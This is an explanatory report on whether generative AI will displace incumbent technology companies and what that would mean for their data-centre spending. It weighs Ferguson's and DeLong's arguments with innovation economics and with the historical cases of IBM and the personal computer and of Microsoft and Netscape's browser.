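# AI displacement of incumbent technology companies: how fast it is going and what it means for data-centre investment

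## The claim that successful AI would displace the big technology companies

Most people use computers through the products of a few American companies. Alphabet owns Google, the leading search engine. Microsoft sells the standard office software, Amazon runs the best-known online shop, Apple makes the iPhone, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Each is an incumbent, a company that already dominates a market when a new technology arrives. Most are also platform companies, which connect users with advertisers, sellers or software makers and earn money by controlling that connection. Google, for example, offers search for free and charges advertisers for a place among the results.

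Positions like these have ended before, when the basic technology people use for computing changed, as it did when personal computers replaced mainframes. Companies that dominated the old technology have often lost ground in these changes, which are called platform shifts. Generative AI, which produces text, pictures and program code on request, may be the next one. Its best-known product is the chatbot ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, are AI labs, meaning companies that train the leading models.

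The incumbents are building AI as well. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites a projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will together invest more than $700 billion in 2026. They must fund this by borrowing or from the cash that their existing businesses bring in, and AI might take over those businesses. So AI could succeed as a technology while the companies that paid for its data centres lose money on it.

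### Ferguson's argument

Charles Ferguson made the case for displacement in June 2025 in *How AI Will Disrupt Big Tech*, an essay for the commentary site Project Syndicate that the Taipei Times reprinted in full. Ferguson invests in AI start-ups, directed the Oscar-winning documentary *Inside Job*, and thirty years ago founded a company that made a tool for building websites.

Ferguson begins with search. Google makes most of its money from the advertisements among its search results, and Ferguson thinks that sorting through the links and ads has become a chore, whereas a chatbot gives the answer directly. He put the growth in chatbot use at about 10 percent a month and expected ChatGPT alone to take in more than $10 billion in 2025. Google had already released its own answering service, AI Mode, but direct answers give users less reason to click, and Google earns from clicks. Economists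 call it cannibalisation when a company's new product reduces sales of its older one, and Ferguson finds it hard to see how Google can respond "without destroying itself".

Microsoft's word processor and spreadsheet must still open documents that customers have made over decades, so the company can add an AI "copilot" but cannot change much underneath. Ferguson gives the example of a job hunter who wants software to find the head of every AI start-up around San Francisco with revenue under $10 million, write each one a personal email, attach a CV and track the replies. Microsoft could add this to Office, but a start-up could design its software for the task from the beginning. The old file formats also protect Microsoft, though, because a customer with twenty years of spreadsheets has a good reason to stay with the program that reads them.

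Ferguson attributes Amazon's strength to its warehouses and delivery network, and to its software for finding and comparing goods. A shopping agent, an AI program that searches many shops and orders on the buyer's behalf, gets around the software but does not replace the warehouses. He expects Amazon's advantages to erode quickly once such agents work well, and concedes that they did not yet do so in mid-2025.

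The falling cost of writing software turns these complaints into a claim about the whole industry. Ferguson had heard estimates that AI raised programmers' output by 25 to 100 percent in a single year, and he kept meeting start-ups with a handful of employees that had built their entire product in a few weeks or months. Later research supports part of this. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) finds that generative AI mainly encourages the entry of small firms, contrary to the worry that it would favour large ones. But entering a market is a long way from displacing its incumbents. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) describes an inverted development curve for products that contain a language model, in which a prototype comes quickly but a dependable product is much harder, because the same request can give different outputs and developers cannot list the failures in advance. Most entrants can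 also use the same models, so a prototype gives nobody a lead. Cheaper coding also helps incumbents such as Microsoft. Incumbents should expect many more challengers, but cheaper software alone is no reason to think that any of them will grow large.

Ferguson concludes that AI could make much of the technology sector obsolete "faster and more forcefully" than earlier disruptions did, though he presents this as his "sense". He names three earlier disruptions, the shifts from mainframes to personal computers, from landlines to mobile devices, and from cable television to streaming, but gives no dates or durations for any of them. In *Charles Ferguson worries that our policymaking infrastructure is incapable...* (2026), he still holds that AI will change everything, and fast.

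He also has a financial interest in the outcome. The note at the foot of the Taipei Times reprint lists direct investments in Apple, Microsoft, the chip maker Nvidia and many AI start-ups, as well as stakes in six AI venture funds. The start-ups include Perplexity, Paradigm, FuseAI and Etched, which the essay presents as challengers to Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and the existing processor makers. He discloses no direct holding in Google or Amazon. His interests do not refute the argument, and he holds some of the companies he expects to suffer, but his examples of promising challengers are hardly a neutral sample.

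### DeLong's reply

The economist Brad DeLong replied as soon as the essay appeared, in *Monopoly Profits, AI Arms Races, & the Mirage of Silicon Valley Platform-Oligopoly Disruption*. He agrees with most of what Ferguson says about the technology, including that people will prefer to ask in ordinary language and that the old interfaces will go. But he doubts that newcomers will build the replacements. The incumbents, he argues, will spend as much as it takes "to absolutely swamp anybody else's efforts with our own", and they can afford to because of their monopoly profits. A company with a rich search or advertising business can give AI away, while a start-up has to charge for it or find someone to cover the losses. He cites the precedent of Microsoft's free web browser, which crippled Netscape in the late 1990s.

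This defence offers shareholders little comfort. DeLong describes companies spending fortunes on services they do not expect to charge for, and he is puzzled that investors reward them. He also concedes to Ferguson that the giants will survive only by "changing themselves utterly", and that companies that depend on them, such as publishers who rely on visitors from Google, are in real danger. Smaller firms that sold answers or writing help face a more direct threat. *AI and the Economy* (2026) lists Chegg (study help), Stack Overflow (programming questions) and Grammarly among firms whose traditional service AI systems increasingly provide, and predicts that many of them will restructure.

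DeLong's reply depends on challengers running short of money, and the evidence for that is mixed. Entry has become expensive. Project Syndicate's *Why AI Is Unlike Previous Tech Booms* (2026) contrasts the $500,000 that Facebook first raised with a projected $7 trillion of AI investment across the industry by 2030. Incumbents can also absorb a rival before it grows. Ferguson himself recounts how Google paid $3 billion for the staff and technology of the start-up Character.AI without formally buying the company, and how Microsoft and Amazon made similar deals. In August 2024, *Why AI Isn't Leapfrogging Incumbents*, from the venture investor's research arm Contrary Research, reported that promising AI start-ups such as Cohere and Harvey still had revenues of $30 million to $100 million, while the incumbents earned billions.

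That comparison soon became outdated. Contrary Research put OpenAI's revenue at $3.4 billion in June 2024, and a year later Ferguson expected more than $10 billion. Outside capital has also been plentiful. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) reports Stanford's figure of $285.9 billion for private AI investment in the United States in 2025. In *Rashomon-AI* (2026), DeLong restates his view that every company with a platform monopoly except Apple is spending whatever it must to keep OpenAI away from its users. But he also recalls predicting that the taxi company Uber would fail, and being wrong because investors were willing to subsidise its rides for long enough. If investors will do the same for an AI lab, monopoly profits will be much less useful for keeping it out.

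### Why a rich company might fail to respond, or succeed

Ferguson's Google, which sees the danger but cannot act on it, resembles the companies in Clayton Christensen's theory of the innovator's dilemma. Christensen, a Harvard management scholar, studied makers of disk drives. The established makers led when a new drive was better in ways that existing customers valued, such as storing more. They languished or failed, and new companies led, when a drive was worse by that standard but smaller, lighter or more rugged. Their managers had sensible reasons to hold back, because the new drives promised lower margins and small markets, and their best customers had no use for them. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) reviewed later research and found that an innovation can disrupt one company and help another, depending on how each makes its money. By Ferguson's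 own account chatbots already serve ordinary users better than search does, and incumbents usually win contests over products that their main customers want, so Google's difficulty lies in its advertising model. The review also found that executives who see an innovation as a threat do release money for it, but that other kinds of inertia can still stop the company from adopting it. Some incumbents kept their lead by setting up a separate unit that could pursue the new business on its own terms. DeLong is probably right that the money will flow, but Christensen's evidence suggests that money is only part of the problem.

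Kenneth Arrow showed in 1962 that a monopolist can have less reason to innovate than a newcomer, even without managerial inertia. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 a year from its old product and would earn 120 from a new technology that makes the old one obsolete. It would gain only 20 by innovating. A newcomer with no old profit to lose would gain the whole 120, and so has a far stronger reason to invest. Economists call this the replacement effect, because the monopolist's new profit largely replaces its old profit. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, stresses that Arrow's monopolist is assumed to face no rival, so it goes on earning 100 if it does nothing.

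Google does face rivals, which changes the calculation. In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery modelled an incumbent and a newcomer bidding for the same patent. For example, the incumbent might earn 120 if it won, but if the newcomer won, the two would compete, and the incumbent would earn 50 and the newcomer 40. The incumbent could then bid up to 70 (120 minus 50) and the newcomer only 40. The incumbent outbids the newcomer because competition would reduce total profit from 120 to 90. DeLong's argument has the same structure. The incumbent loses this advantage if the new technology makes the old one worthless, since the newcomer would then earn all 120 and both would have the same amount at stake. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty shifts the advantage further towards the challenger. Until someone succeeds, the incumbent still collects its old profit, so it has less reason to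 hurry, and in her model it invests less than the challenger. Much therefore depends on whether AI assistants replace search and office software outright, as Ferguson's argument about obsolescence requires, or compete alongside them.

Teece (2018), in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy*, restates his 1986 explanation of why pioneers so often fail to profit from their inventions. If rivals can copy an invention easily, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, meaning the other things a company needs to turn the invention into sales. Apple profited from the iPod, for example, although other companies had sold MP3 players first. For an AI assistant, the complementary assets that incumbents already have include a place on the phones and in the programs that people use, private data such as a firm's email, and long-standing customers. Azoulay, Krieger and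 Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, apply the theory to generative AI. They expect neither patents nor secrecy to keep newcomers out for long, and they name six complementary assets, among them computing power, non-public training data and the data that users generate when using a model. They therefore predict a concentrated market in which newcomers build applications on top of models that a few large companies control, much as app makers depend on the owners of smartphone platforms.

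Yet a newcomer can acquire such assets. Azoulay and his co-authors themselves report that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users by November 2023, which gave OpenAI customers and usage data within a year of ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI could also rent its computing power.

### What counts as displacement, and as fast

Displacement means that a new technology takes over the job that an incumbent's main product does. Usually the incumbent's growth slows first, then its revenue falls, then its profit disappears, and the delays between these stages can be long. A search company that is losing users can keep its revenue up by showing more advertisements to those who remain, and a company with shrinking revenue can protect its profit for years by cutting costs. Slower growth is also weak evidence of displacement, because every market slows as it matures. And if users leave Google's links for Google's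 own AI answers and the advertisers follow them, Google has replaced its own product and kept the revenue, and no competitor has displaced it.

Ferguson's "faster" needs a baseline. One possible baseline is how long incumbents in earlier platform shifts took to reach each degree of displacement after the new technology arrived. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so the AI shift is about four years old as of late 2026. The comparison is valid only between similar degrees of displacement. Comparing the time AI took to slow an incumbent's growth with the time personal computers took to destroy IBM's profit would make AI look fast whether or not it is.

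The other yardstick comes from the companies' own investments. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money that a company spends on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. Suppose a company's business brings in $700 million of cash in a year before capex, which is its operating cash flow, and the company spends $600 million on servers. Its free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, is $100 million. Its profit falls by much less than $600 million, because accountants spread the cost of the servers over their useful life, the years in which they expect the servers to earn money. The yearly share is called depreciation. With a useful life of six years it is $100 million, so the company can report a healthy profit in a year when it spends most of the cash its business brought in.

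Now suppose that the servers stop earning after three years. Their true cost was $200 million a year, so reported profit was $100 million too high in each of the three years, and the company must write off the remaining $300 million at once. In *Mind The GAAP Again*, the blogger dshr (2026) suspects a similar gap in AI hardware, by analogy with Bitcoin miners who spread the cost of their machines evenly over five years although the machines' earning power collapsed much sooner. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) also describes the risk that companies may not recover their capital before the next generation of hardware arrives, but judges that other factors substantially reduce the concern.

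Wang and Chen turn this into a simple test of whether AI spending pays for itself in a given year:

AI revenue ≥ capex ÷ useful life + running costs + cost of capital × money invested

If the imaginary company has running costs of $80 million a year and a cost of capital of 10 percent, its servers must bring in $240 million a year over six years: $100 million to recover their purchase price, $80 million for running costs and $60 million for capital. If the same servers, with the same customers, earn for only three years, recovering the purchase price takes $200 million a year and the total rises to $340 million.

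An asset's useful life is the company's own estimate of how long it has to recover the asset's cost. The hyperscalers (Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which run very large data centres) have in recent years assumed roughly five or six years for most servers, and much longer for buildings. A server bought today would have ample time to pay for itself if displacement took fifteen years, but not if it happened within five. Because the companies buy more servers every year, even a slow shift would leave some that had not yet paid for themselves. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) points out that AI models lose value with age, as hardware does, so the lead of any AI lab challenging these companies also loses value over time.

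### Three ways the spending could turn out

If demand for AI disappoints, the servers will be partly idle and revenue will fall short of the $240 million. The companies will lose much of what they invested but keep their old businesses, because people who do not adopt AI assistants will go on using search engines and spreadsheets.

Alternatively, demand could arrive and the incumbents could keep the profit. Google would sell advertisements beside its AI answers, Microsoft would charge for its copilots, and paying customers would fill the data centres. Ferguson would then have been right about the technology but wrong that it would displace the incumbents, and the spending on data centres would have paid off.

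The remaining possibility is that demand arrives but the profit goes to newcomers or customers, so the incumbents can lose even if AI does everything its makers promised. The writer Dan Davies gives the clearest example, which DeLong (2026) republished with approval in *Meet the New Economy, Same as the Old Economy*. A monopolist earns 100, and its profit will fall to 90 if it makes a big investment and to 50 if it does not. It should invest, even though it will end up poorer than it began. Davies expects users to get the benefit, since Google cannot charge for search without losing them and already charges advertisers as much as they will pay. DeLong had made a similar point in 2025 in *I Badly Want a Map to the Likely Consequences...*, suggesting that Google might match the chatbots' answers and still lose its old advertising income.

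Customers have often gained more from an invention than its makers have. *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation* lists customers, suppliers and imitators among the frequent winners, and Teece finds that the pioneers of the most widely useful technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value. DeLong (2025), in *The AI-Bubble's Most Likely Endgame Looks to Be Not Apocalypse*, expects the same of AI models, which he thinks will make poor businesses because they are expensive to run and rivals soon match them. Wang and Chen warn that a cloud company may have to invest to keep its customers and still destroy value if the new capacity earns a low return on invested capital (yearly operating profit after tax, divided by the money invested to earn it).

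This outcome is worse than an ordinary bad investment because the threatened business is also paying for the construction. The company in the earlier example has $700 million of operating cash flow and $600 million of capex. If newcomers take enough of its existing business to cut operating cash flow to $550 million, its free cash flow falls from $100 million to minus $50 million, and it must borrow or stop building. Either way, it still has to record depreciation on the servers it already owns.

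Companies that rent computing power to the newcomers have some protection. An AI lab that takes users from Google still has to run its models somewhere, often in a data centre belonging to Google, Amazon or Microsoft. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how cloud companies buy a stake in a lab, which spends the money on their computing services, so that they collect both the revenue and any rise in the value of the stake. Anthropic, for example, has committed to buying Amazon's Trainium chips and also pays Amazon for cloud services. DeLong named Microsoft, Amazon and Google as companies that might profit from supplying computing capacity at scale, though he admitted that he did not understand why Amazon's cloud business was already so profitable. He did not name Meta, which relies on advertising.

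Renting computing capacity to AI companies only partly protects the big technology companies from displacement. The rent is a fraction of what an AI company earns, and it may replace little of the income from a lost search or software monopoly. Some of the rent is also money that the cloud company itself invested in the AI company. A stake in the AI company helps offset the cloud company's losses if the AI company succeeds at its expense, but if the AI company fails, the cloud company loses both the rent and its investment.

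## IBM and the personal computer

The first of Ferguson's three precedents is the shift from mainframes to personal computers, and IBM suffered most from it. IBM's case does not fit well with the view that incumbents lose because they are slow. It was selling a personal computer six years after the first ones appeared, and for a while the rest of the industry copied it. IBM's large losses began ten years after its personal computer went on sale.

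### Mainframes and the first personal computers

Mainframes are the big central computers on which banks, airlines and governments keep their records. IBM's hold on the mainframe market goes back to 1964, when it introduced the System/360, a family of machines that could all run the same programs. A customer could start with a small machine and move up without rewriting anything, and the more programs it wrote, the more it would cost to switch to another manufacturer. Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, trace IBM's later troubles to the strength of this business. The System/360 line brought in more revenue than any other in computing for over two decades, and IBM had launched it against the wishes of every manager in charge of an existing computer.

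The first personal computers were kits for hobbyists, such as the Altair of 1975. That year IBM had revenue of $14.4 billion, a profit of $2.0 billion and 289,000 employees, and until 1979 its managers had no reason to see the new machines as either an opportunity or a threat. Then VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program for the Apple II, gave office workers a use for personal computers, and IBM's corporate customers began to buy them.

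IBM had recently responded poorly to a similar challenge. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) had built a strong business selling engineers minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes, and IBM expected it to pursue companies next. IBM responded with the 4300. The mainframe division insisted that the new machine conform to some of its technology, but the designers gave up full compatibility to include technical advances. IBM priced the 4300 below its mainframes but above DEC's machines. Most customers preferred competitors' products. Many IBM managers concluded that the company's habit of settling everything by internal compromise had ruined the product.

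IBM developed its personal computer outside its usual process, in which decisions alone might have taken two or three years. In 1980 a small group in Boca Raton, Florida, won permission to produce one within about a year. The group reported directly to the chief executive, Frank Cary. Any senior manager could still object to the project, but Cary let it be known that objectors would have to travel to headquarters at once, perhaps the next day, to defend their objection, and nobody objected for a year.

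The group bought most of the parts from outsiders. Intel supplied the processor, and Microsoft, which had 32 employees when IBM first called, supplied the operating system. IBM published the technical details so that other firms could write software and make add-ons, an approach engineers call an open system. Until then, IBM had always designed its products in-house and kept the details secret. It sold the machine through the retailers Sears and Computerland as well as its own salespeople.

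The IBM PC went on sale in August 1981. The group behind it had officially forecast sales of a little over 200,000 machines, a figure it kept low because it did not dare tell its superiors what it really expected. The first models sold several million. By 1984 the PC business had revenue of more than $4 billion, and as a separate firm it would have been the third-largest computer company in the world.

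### How IBM lost control of the PC

Any manufacturer could buy the same chips from Intel and the same operating system from Microsoft. The main part that belonged to IBM was the BIOS, the built-in software that starts the machine, and Compaq and others soon found legal ways to reproduce it. Their "clones" ran the same programs as IBM's machines and usually cost less. IBM could keep its lead only by making better PCs sooner than the clone makers, but in 1986 Compaq brought out the first PC with Intel's new 80386 processor.

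IBM then tried to regain control of the PC standard. Its redesigned PC, the PS/2, had a proprietary internal connection that did not accept customers' existing expansion cards, and IBM stopped selling its popular older PC/AT in the United States to push buyers to the PS/2. IBM's large-systems managers valued the new connection because it would help PCs reach data on mainframes, but few PC buyers wanted that yet. In the summer of 1988, a group of rivals including Compaq and HP announced a connection of their own that worked with the old cards, so buyers could ignore IBM's design without losing anything.

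IBM was also developing a new operating system, OS/2, with Microsoft. The partnership broke up around 1990, when Microsoft released Windows 3.0, which competed directly with OS/2. Windows has been the industry standard since the early 1990s. Microsoft, unlike IBM, won the market before it began to act as if it owned it. Leadership in the PC industry was hard to keep, and *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry* (Bresnahan, 2004) describes several waves of creative destruction in its first twenty years.

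### Why the early lead did not last

Companies often gain by running two businesses that share a brand, factories or sales force. Economists call these gains economies of scope. Bresnahan and colleagues argue that IBM faced diseconomies of scope, in which having to share something leaves each business worse off. A company can give a new unit its own offices, suppliers and rules, but the unit cannot have a separate reputation if it sells to the same customers under the company's name.

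IBM's mainframe customers paid high prices for reliability. In the PC market speed mattered more, and some failures were inevitable. The PCjr, a home model launched in 1983, had a tiny keyboard that people inside and outside the company mocked, and IBM had to write off much of the stock. Later the only supplier of hard drives for the PC/AT delivered faulty ones. Most small PC makers would have been happy with the PCjr's sales, but IBM's mainframe managers, who had spent years building the company's image, complained that the PC group was damaging it.

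IBM's salespeople had a more basic complaint. They lived on commissions and were used to controlling everything IBM sold to their accounts. Now Sears and Computerland were selling IBM products to some of the same customers, and the salespeople earned no commission on a sizeable part of more than $4 billion in revenue.

Top management gave up its experiment with an independent PC group in stages. In 1983, less than two years after the launch, the group lost its direct line to the chief executive, and its head, Don Estridge, began spending several days a week at headquarters in Armonk, New York, seeking approvals. In January 1985 another division took over all sales through retailers, which ended the experiment, and that June IBM moved two hundred of the group's executives from Florida to a site near headquarters. From then on IBM's new PCs were reliable but expensive, and they arrived later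 than competitors' machines. IBM developed the PS/2 under these arrangements.

Kenneth Arrow's replacement effect, which gives a monopolist little reason to destroy its own profits, does not explain this. In the early 1980s PCs took almost no business from mainframes, and the PC and mainframe divisions were fighting over IBM's name and customers well before their products competed. Bresnahan and colleagues also reject the popular view that IBM's mistake was to let Intel and Microsoft supply the key parts. Other companies were about to launch business PCs, and IBM could not have built everything itself in time to set the standard.

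Their account weakens the case for one of Christensen's remedies, putting the new business in a separate unit. IBM did this under the chief executive's protection, and it worked while the unit was too small to conflict with the older business. As the new business grew, the old one had more reason to seek control of it. On this theory, only selling or spinning off the unit would have ended the conflict.

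It is less clear that independence would have saved IBM's position. Bresnahan and colleagues concede that nobody can say with confidence what would have happened. An independent PC company would still have faced clone makers that bought the same parts, in a business where most of the profit went to Microsoft and Intel. Bresnahan and colleagues also chose IBM and Microsoft to illustrate their theory, so the two cases don't show how often incumbents fail for this reason.

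### From slower growth to large losses

| Year | Revenue | Net profit | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975, first personal computers | $14.4 billion | $2.0 billion | 289,000 |
| 1984, highest profit of the period | $45.9 billion | $6.6 billion | 395,000 |
| 1990, last year before the losses | $69.0 billion | $6.0 billion | 374,000 |
| 1993, largest loss | $62.7 billion | –$8.1 billion | 256,000 |
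| 1994, fewest employees | $64.1 billion | $3.0 billion | 220,000 |

IBM's revenue grew by about 14 percent a year from 1975 to 1984 and by about 7 percent a year from 1984 to 1990, so growth slowed roughly ten years after personal computers first went on sale. Revenue first fell in 1991, sixteen years after the first personal computers. IBM also made a loss that year, and it lost about $16 billion in total from 1991 to 1993. In 1979, when personal computers had been on sale for as long as ChatGPT has been available now, IBM had not yet decided to make one, and its revenue was more than 50 percent higher than in 1975.

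IBM's revenue fell by only 9 percent between 1990 and 1993, but sales of hardware, which had been its most profitable business, fell from about $44 billion to about $31 billion while less profitable services grew. IBM had also built factories and hired staff for growth that never came. It recorded about $24 billion in restructuring charges over the three years, mostly for closing plants and paying people to leave, and without them it would have stayed in profit. A modest fall in revenue can therefore produce a very large loss if a company has already paid for capacity it turns out not to need.

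The PC caused only part of IBM's decline. Bresnahan and colleagues find that the serious challenge to mainframes came about a decade after IBM entered the PC market, and more from makers of minicomputers and workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) than from PC firms. Customers began moving work from mainframes to networks of smaller computers in the early 1990s. IBM's large-systems managers had denied throughout the 1980s that this could happen. If IBM had kept its lead in PCs, the profit would have offset some of its mainframe losses but not prevented them.

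### What share prices forecast in the 1970s

Investors may have foreseen some of this long before IBM's accounts showed it. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, set out to explain why American shares fell so far in the early 1970s and stayed low for about a decade. In their model, new technology destroys the value of old equipment only after a delay, but established companies' share prices drop as soon as investors learn that the technology is coming. The companies that will profit from it are still small and private, so their rising value does not show up in the stock market, and the market as a whole falls.

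*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the total value of listed American companies fell from 113 percent of GDP in 1968 to 45 percent in 1974, then rose to 132 percent by 1996. Companies already on the major exchanges in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981. Microsoft, for instance, first sold shares to the public in 1986. The industries that used the most information technology lost the most value in 1973 and 1974, and some service industries did worse than many manufacturers. Households also saved less, as people would if they expected to be richer later.

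The timing is the hardest part to believe, because Intel had only just developed its second processor by late 1972, and investors would have had to see in it the end of a generation of companies. The oil crisis of October 1973 is a more obvious cause of the fall in companies' market value. *Energy, the Stock Market and the Putty-Clay Investment Model* reports that real energy prices rose 80 percent from 1973 to 1974, while companies' market value fell 40 percent. It also notes that many economists have held that expensive energy in effect made a good part of the country's machinery obsolete.

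Jovanovic replies that an oil shock should hurt today's profits more than those of later years, so share values should have risen relative to output. This argument fails if the damage is permanent. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007) model that case in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, with companies switching to energy-saving equipment and the value of what they already own falling. Oil was also a small part of most companies' costs, and shares in industries that used a lot of it did no worse than others. The industry comparison is better evidence for Jovanovic, because obsolete machinery should have hurt the heaviest energy users most.

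A second difficulty is that the economy should have boomed if investors expected a valuable new technology, but in the 1970s it stagnated. *The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q* shows that good news about computers can produce a fall in share prices as large as the real one, but only alongside a strong expansion, which did not happen. The St. Louis Fed's *New Technology May Cause Stock Volatility* puts more weight on the productivity slowdown, which may have hit listed companies particularly hard while small computer firms flourished. Computers were probably one of several causes of the fall, but nobody has established how much they contributed.

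Even if Hobijn and Jovanovic are entirely right, a fall in share prices is weak evidence of when displacement will arrive. Suppose a company earns 100 a year, investors want a return of 10 percent, and they expect the profit to last for ever. The company is worth 1,000. If investors learn that the profit will stop after seven years, its value drops to about 490. If they had instead expected the profit to grow by 5 percent a year, the company would have been worth 2,000, and news that the profit would stop after fifteen years would have halved its value. The growing company would also lose half its value, with no displacement, if investors began to demand a return of 15 percent.

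The same fall in price can therefore mean that displacement is seven years away, or fifteen, or not coming. The same is true of the fall in software shares in 2026. IBM's revenue rose almost fivefold between 1975 and 1990, and its first annual loss came seventeen years after the market's low point of 1974. The forecast that Hobijn and Jovanovic find in the prices was also about established companies as a group, so an investor could not have used it to tell which of them would recover.

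### What survived

In April 1993 IBM's board brought in Louis Gerstner, who had run the food and tobacco company RJR Nabisco, as chief executive. His predecessor, John Akers, had been preparing to split IBM into independent businesses, roughly in line with the theory of diseconomies of scope. Gerstner cancelled the plan. By then large customers owned computers and software from dozens of suppliers, and he thought they would pay one trusted company to make everything work together. This business depended on IBM's reputation with corporate customers, which the PC division had strained. Services brought in about $35 billion in 2001, around two-fifths of IBM's revenue. IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo in 2005.

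IBM also still sells mainframes. Banks and airlines have programs that are expensive and risky to move, so IBM kept most of these customers even as mainframes became a smaller part of computing. IBM (2026) reported revenue of $17.1 billion for the third quarter of 2026, including $7.8 billion from software, $5.3 billion from consulting and $3.7 billion from infrastructure, which includes mainframes. Mainframe sales were 20 percent lower than a year earlier, after a second-quarter slump that Wheatley (2026) also mentions. Sales jump when a new model comes out and then drop back, and the latest model dates from mid-2025. Revenue from transaction-processing software, much of which runs on mainframes, rose by 9 percent.

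IBM made a profit of $10.6 billion in 2025, well above its 1984 profit before adjusting for inflation. Its revenue was $67.5 billion, slightly less than in 1990, partly because in 2021 it spun off the business that ran customers' computer systems.

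## Microsoft and the web browser

By the mid-1990s Microsoft held the position in personal computers that IBM had lost. Nearly every PC maker installed its Windows operating system, because buyers expected it. In December 1994 the start-up Netscape released Navigator, the first widely popular commercial web browser (a program for viewing web pages), and within months most people on the web were using it. Microsoft overtook Netscape in under four years. DeLong bases his reply to Ferguson on this case of a rich incumbent giving away its own version of a newcomer's product.

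### Why a browser threatened Windows

Software developers wrote mainly for Windows because it had the most users, and people bought Windows because it had the most programs. A better operating system could therefore fail because it launched with few programs. The judge who later tried Microsoft called this the applications barrier to entry.

Programs use an operating system's application programming interfaces, or APIs, to do things like draw a window or save a file. Every system has different APIs, so a program written for Windows will not run on a Macintosh until someone adapts it. Navigator had its own APIs and ran on more than fifteen operating systems, so a program written for Navigator would run on all of them. Netscape also shipped Navigator with Java, a Sun Microsystems technology designed to let the same program run on different operating systems. If enough good programs ran inside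 a browser, buyers would stop caring which operating system they had, and Microsoft would have to compete on price. Users could also try Navigator without giving up Windows, which they would have had to do to switch to a rival operating system.

According to The 1995 Blog's *25 years on* (2020), Netscape's co-founder Marc Andreessen supposedly boasted that the browser would reduce Windows to a set of badly debugged device drivers, the programs that operate a printer or a screen. The browser was a long way from doing that, since Windows 98 had nearly ten thousand APIs and Navigator and Java together had fewer than a thousand. Meanwhile, the web was good for Microsoft because people were buying PCs to get online.

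### How Microsoft responded

Microsoft's top managers heard a formal proposal to build a web browser in April 1994, the month Netscape was founded, and turned it down, although one of Netscape's founding programmers recalled that Microsoft did not really know what a browser was that year. Bresnahan and colleagues explain that Bill Gates, the chief executive, doubted that anyone could make much money from the web's open standards. Microsoft was preparing its own paid online service, MSN, for a mass market that it expected only when fast connections became common.

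Brad Silverberg, a manager, kept a small group working on the web without permission. In April 1995 the group arranged an evening of web browsing for Gates, who stayed online for most of the night. In late May Gates sent his executives a memo called "The Internet Tidal Wave", in which he warned that Netscape's strategy would "commoditize the underlying operating system".

The antitrust trial made many of Microsoft's internal emails public. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* (1999), Microsoft representatives proposed in June 1995 that Netscape leave the browser for Windows 95 to Microsoft. Netscape could keep the Macintosh and older versions of Windows, and would get early access to technical information it needed. Netscape did not accept the offer, and Microsoft stopped pursuing it in mid-July.

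Microsoft's developers planned to sell their browser, Internet Explorer, in a package of extras for Windows 95. Senior executives decided to include it in Windows at no charge, although Netscape earned a significant part of its revenue from browser licences. The first version, released in July 1995, was hastily adapted from a University of Illinois browser, and users had little reason to choose it. Microsoft then spent more than $100 million a year on development and about $30 million on marketing. It put the work in a new division outside the Windows group, much as IBM had done with its PC, and the division grew to 4,500 people. By the third version, in August 1996, there was only a modest gap in quality between Internet Explorer and Netscape's browser.

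Microsoft executives did not expect a free browser of similar quality to be enough, because people rarely change a program that already works. They therefore targeted the two places where most people got their first browser.

PC makers had to accept a Windows licence that forbade them to remove Internet Explorer. They could still add Navigator, but a second browser confused beginners, and the PC makers paid for the support calls. From August 1996 Microsoft mixed browser code into files that Windows needed, so that deleting them would cripple the computer. It also delayed Windows 98 until after the 1997 Christmas season to build in Internet Explorer 4, although PC makers wanted the new system sooner.

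Internet providers did not depend on Windows, so Microsoft had to offer them free software, lower fees or cash to adopt its browser. America Online (AOL), the largest provider, refused money and asked for a place on the Windows desktop, which Microsoft had reserved for MSN. Microsoft resisted and then agreed, and AOL made Internet Explorer its standard browser. Many MSN employees resigned over the following year.

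### From 80 percent to a tie

The Department of Justice's *The Success of Microsoft's Effort to Maximize Internet Explorer's Usage Share* (2006) reproduces the court's figures for each browser's usage share.

| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer | Who made the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | over 80% | about 5% | Microsoft |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | AdKnowledge |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Microsoft |
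| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | AdKnowledge |

Internet Explorer grew quickly on every measure, but its exact share and Navigator's are uncertain. AdKnowledge, which delivered advertisements to websites and logged which browser displayed them, missed some AOL users, so Internet Explorer's true share in 1998 was probably about five points higher than its counts showed. The early figures for Navigator are less certain. *An Analysis of the Government's Economic Case in U.S. v. Microsoft* notes that counts of this kind also missed much of the activity on online services in 1996, and that including it lowers both companies' shares. Microsoft's economist at the trial presented a survey in which Navigator held steady at about 55 percent through most of 1997, but the judge gave it no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions.

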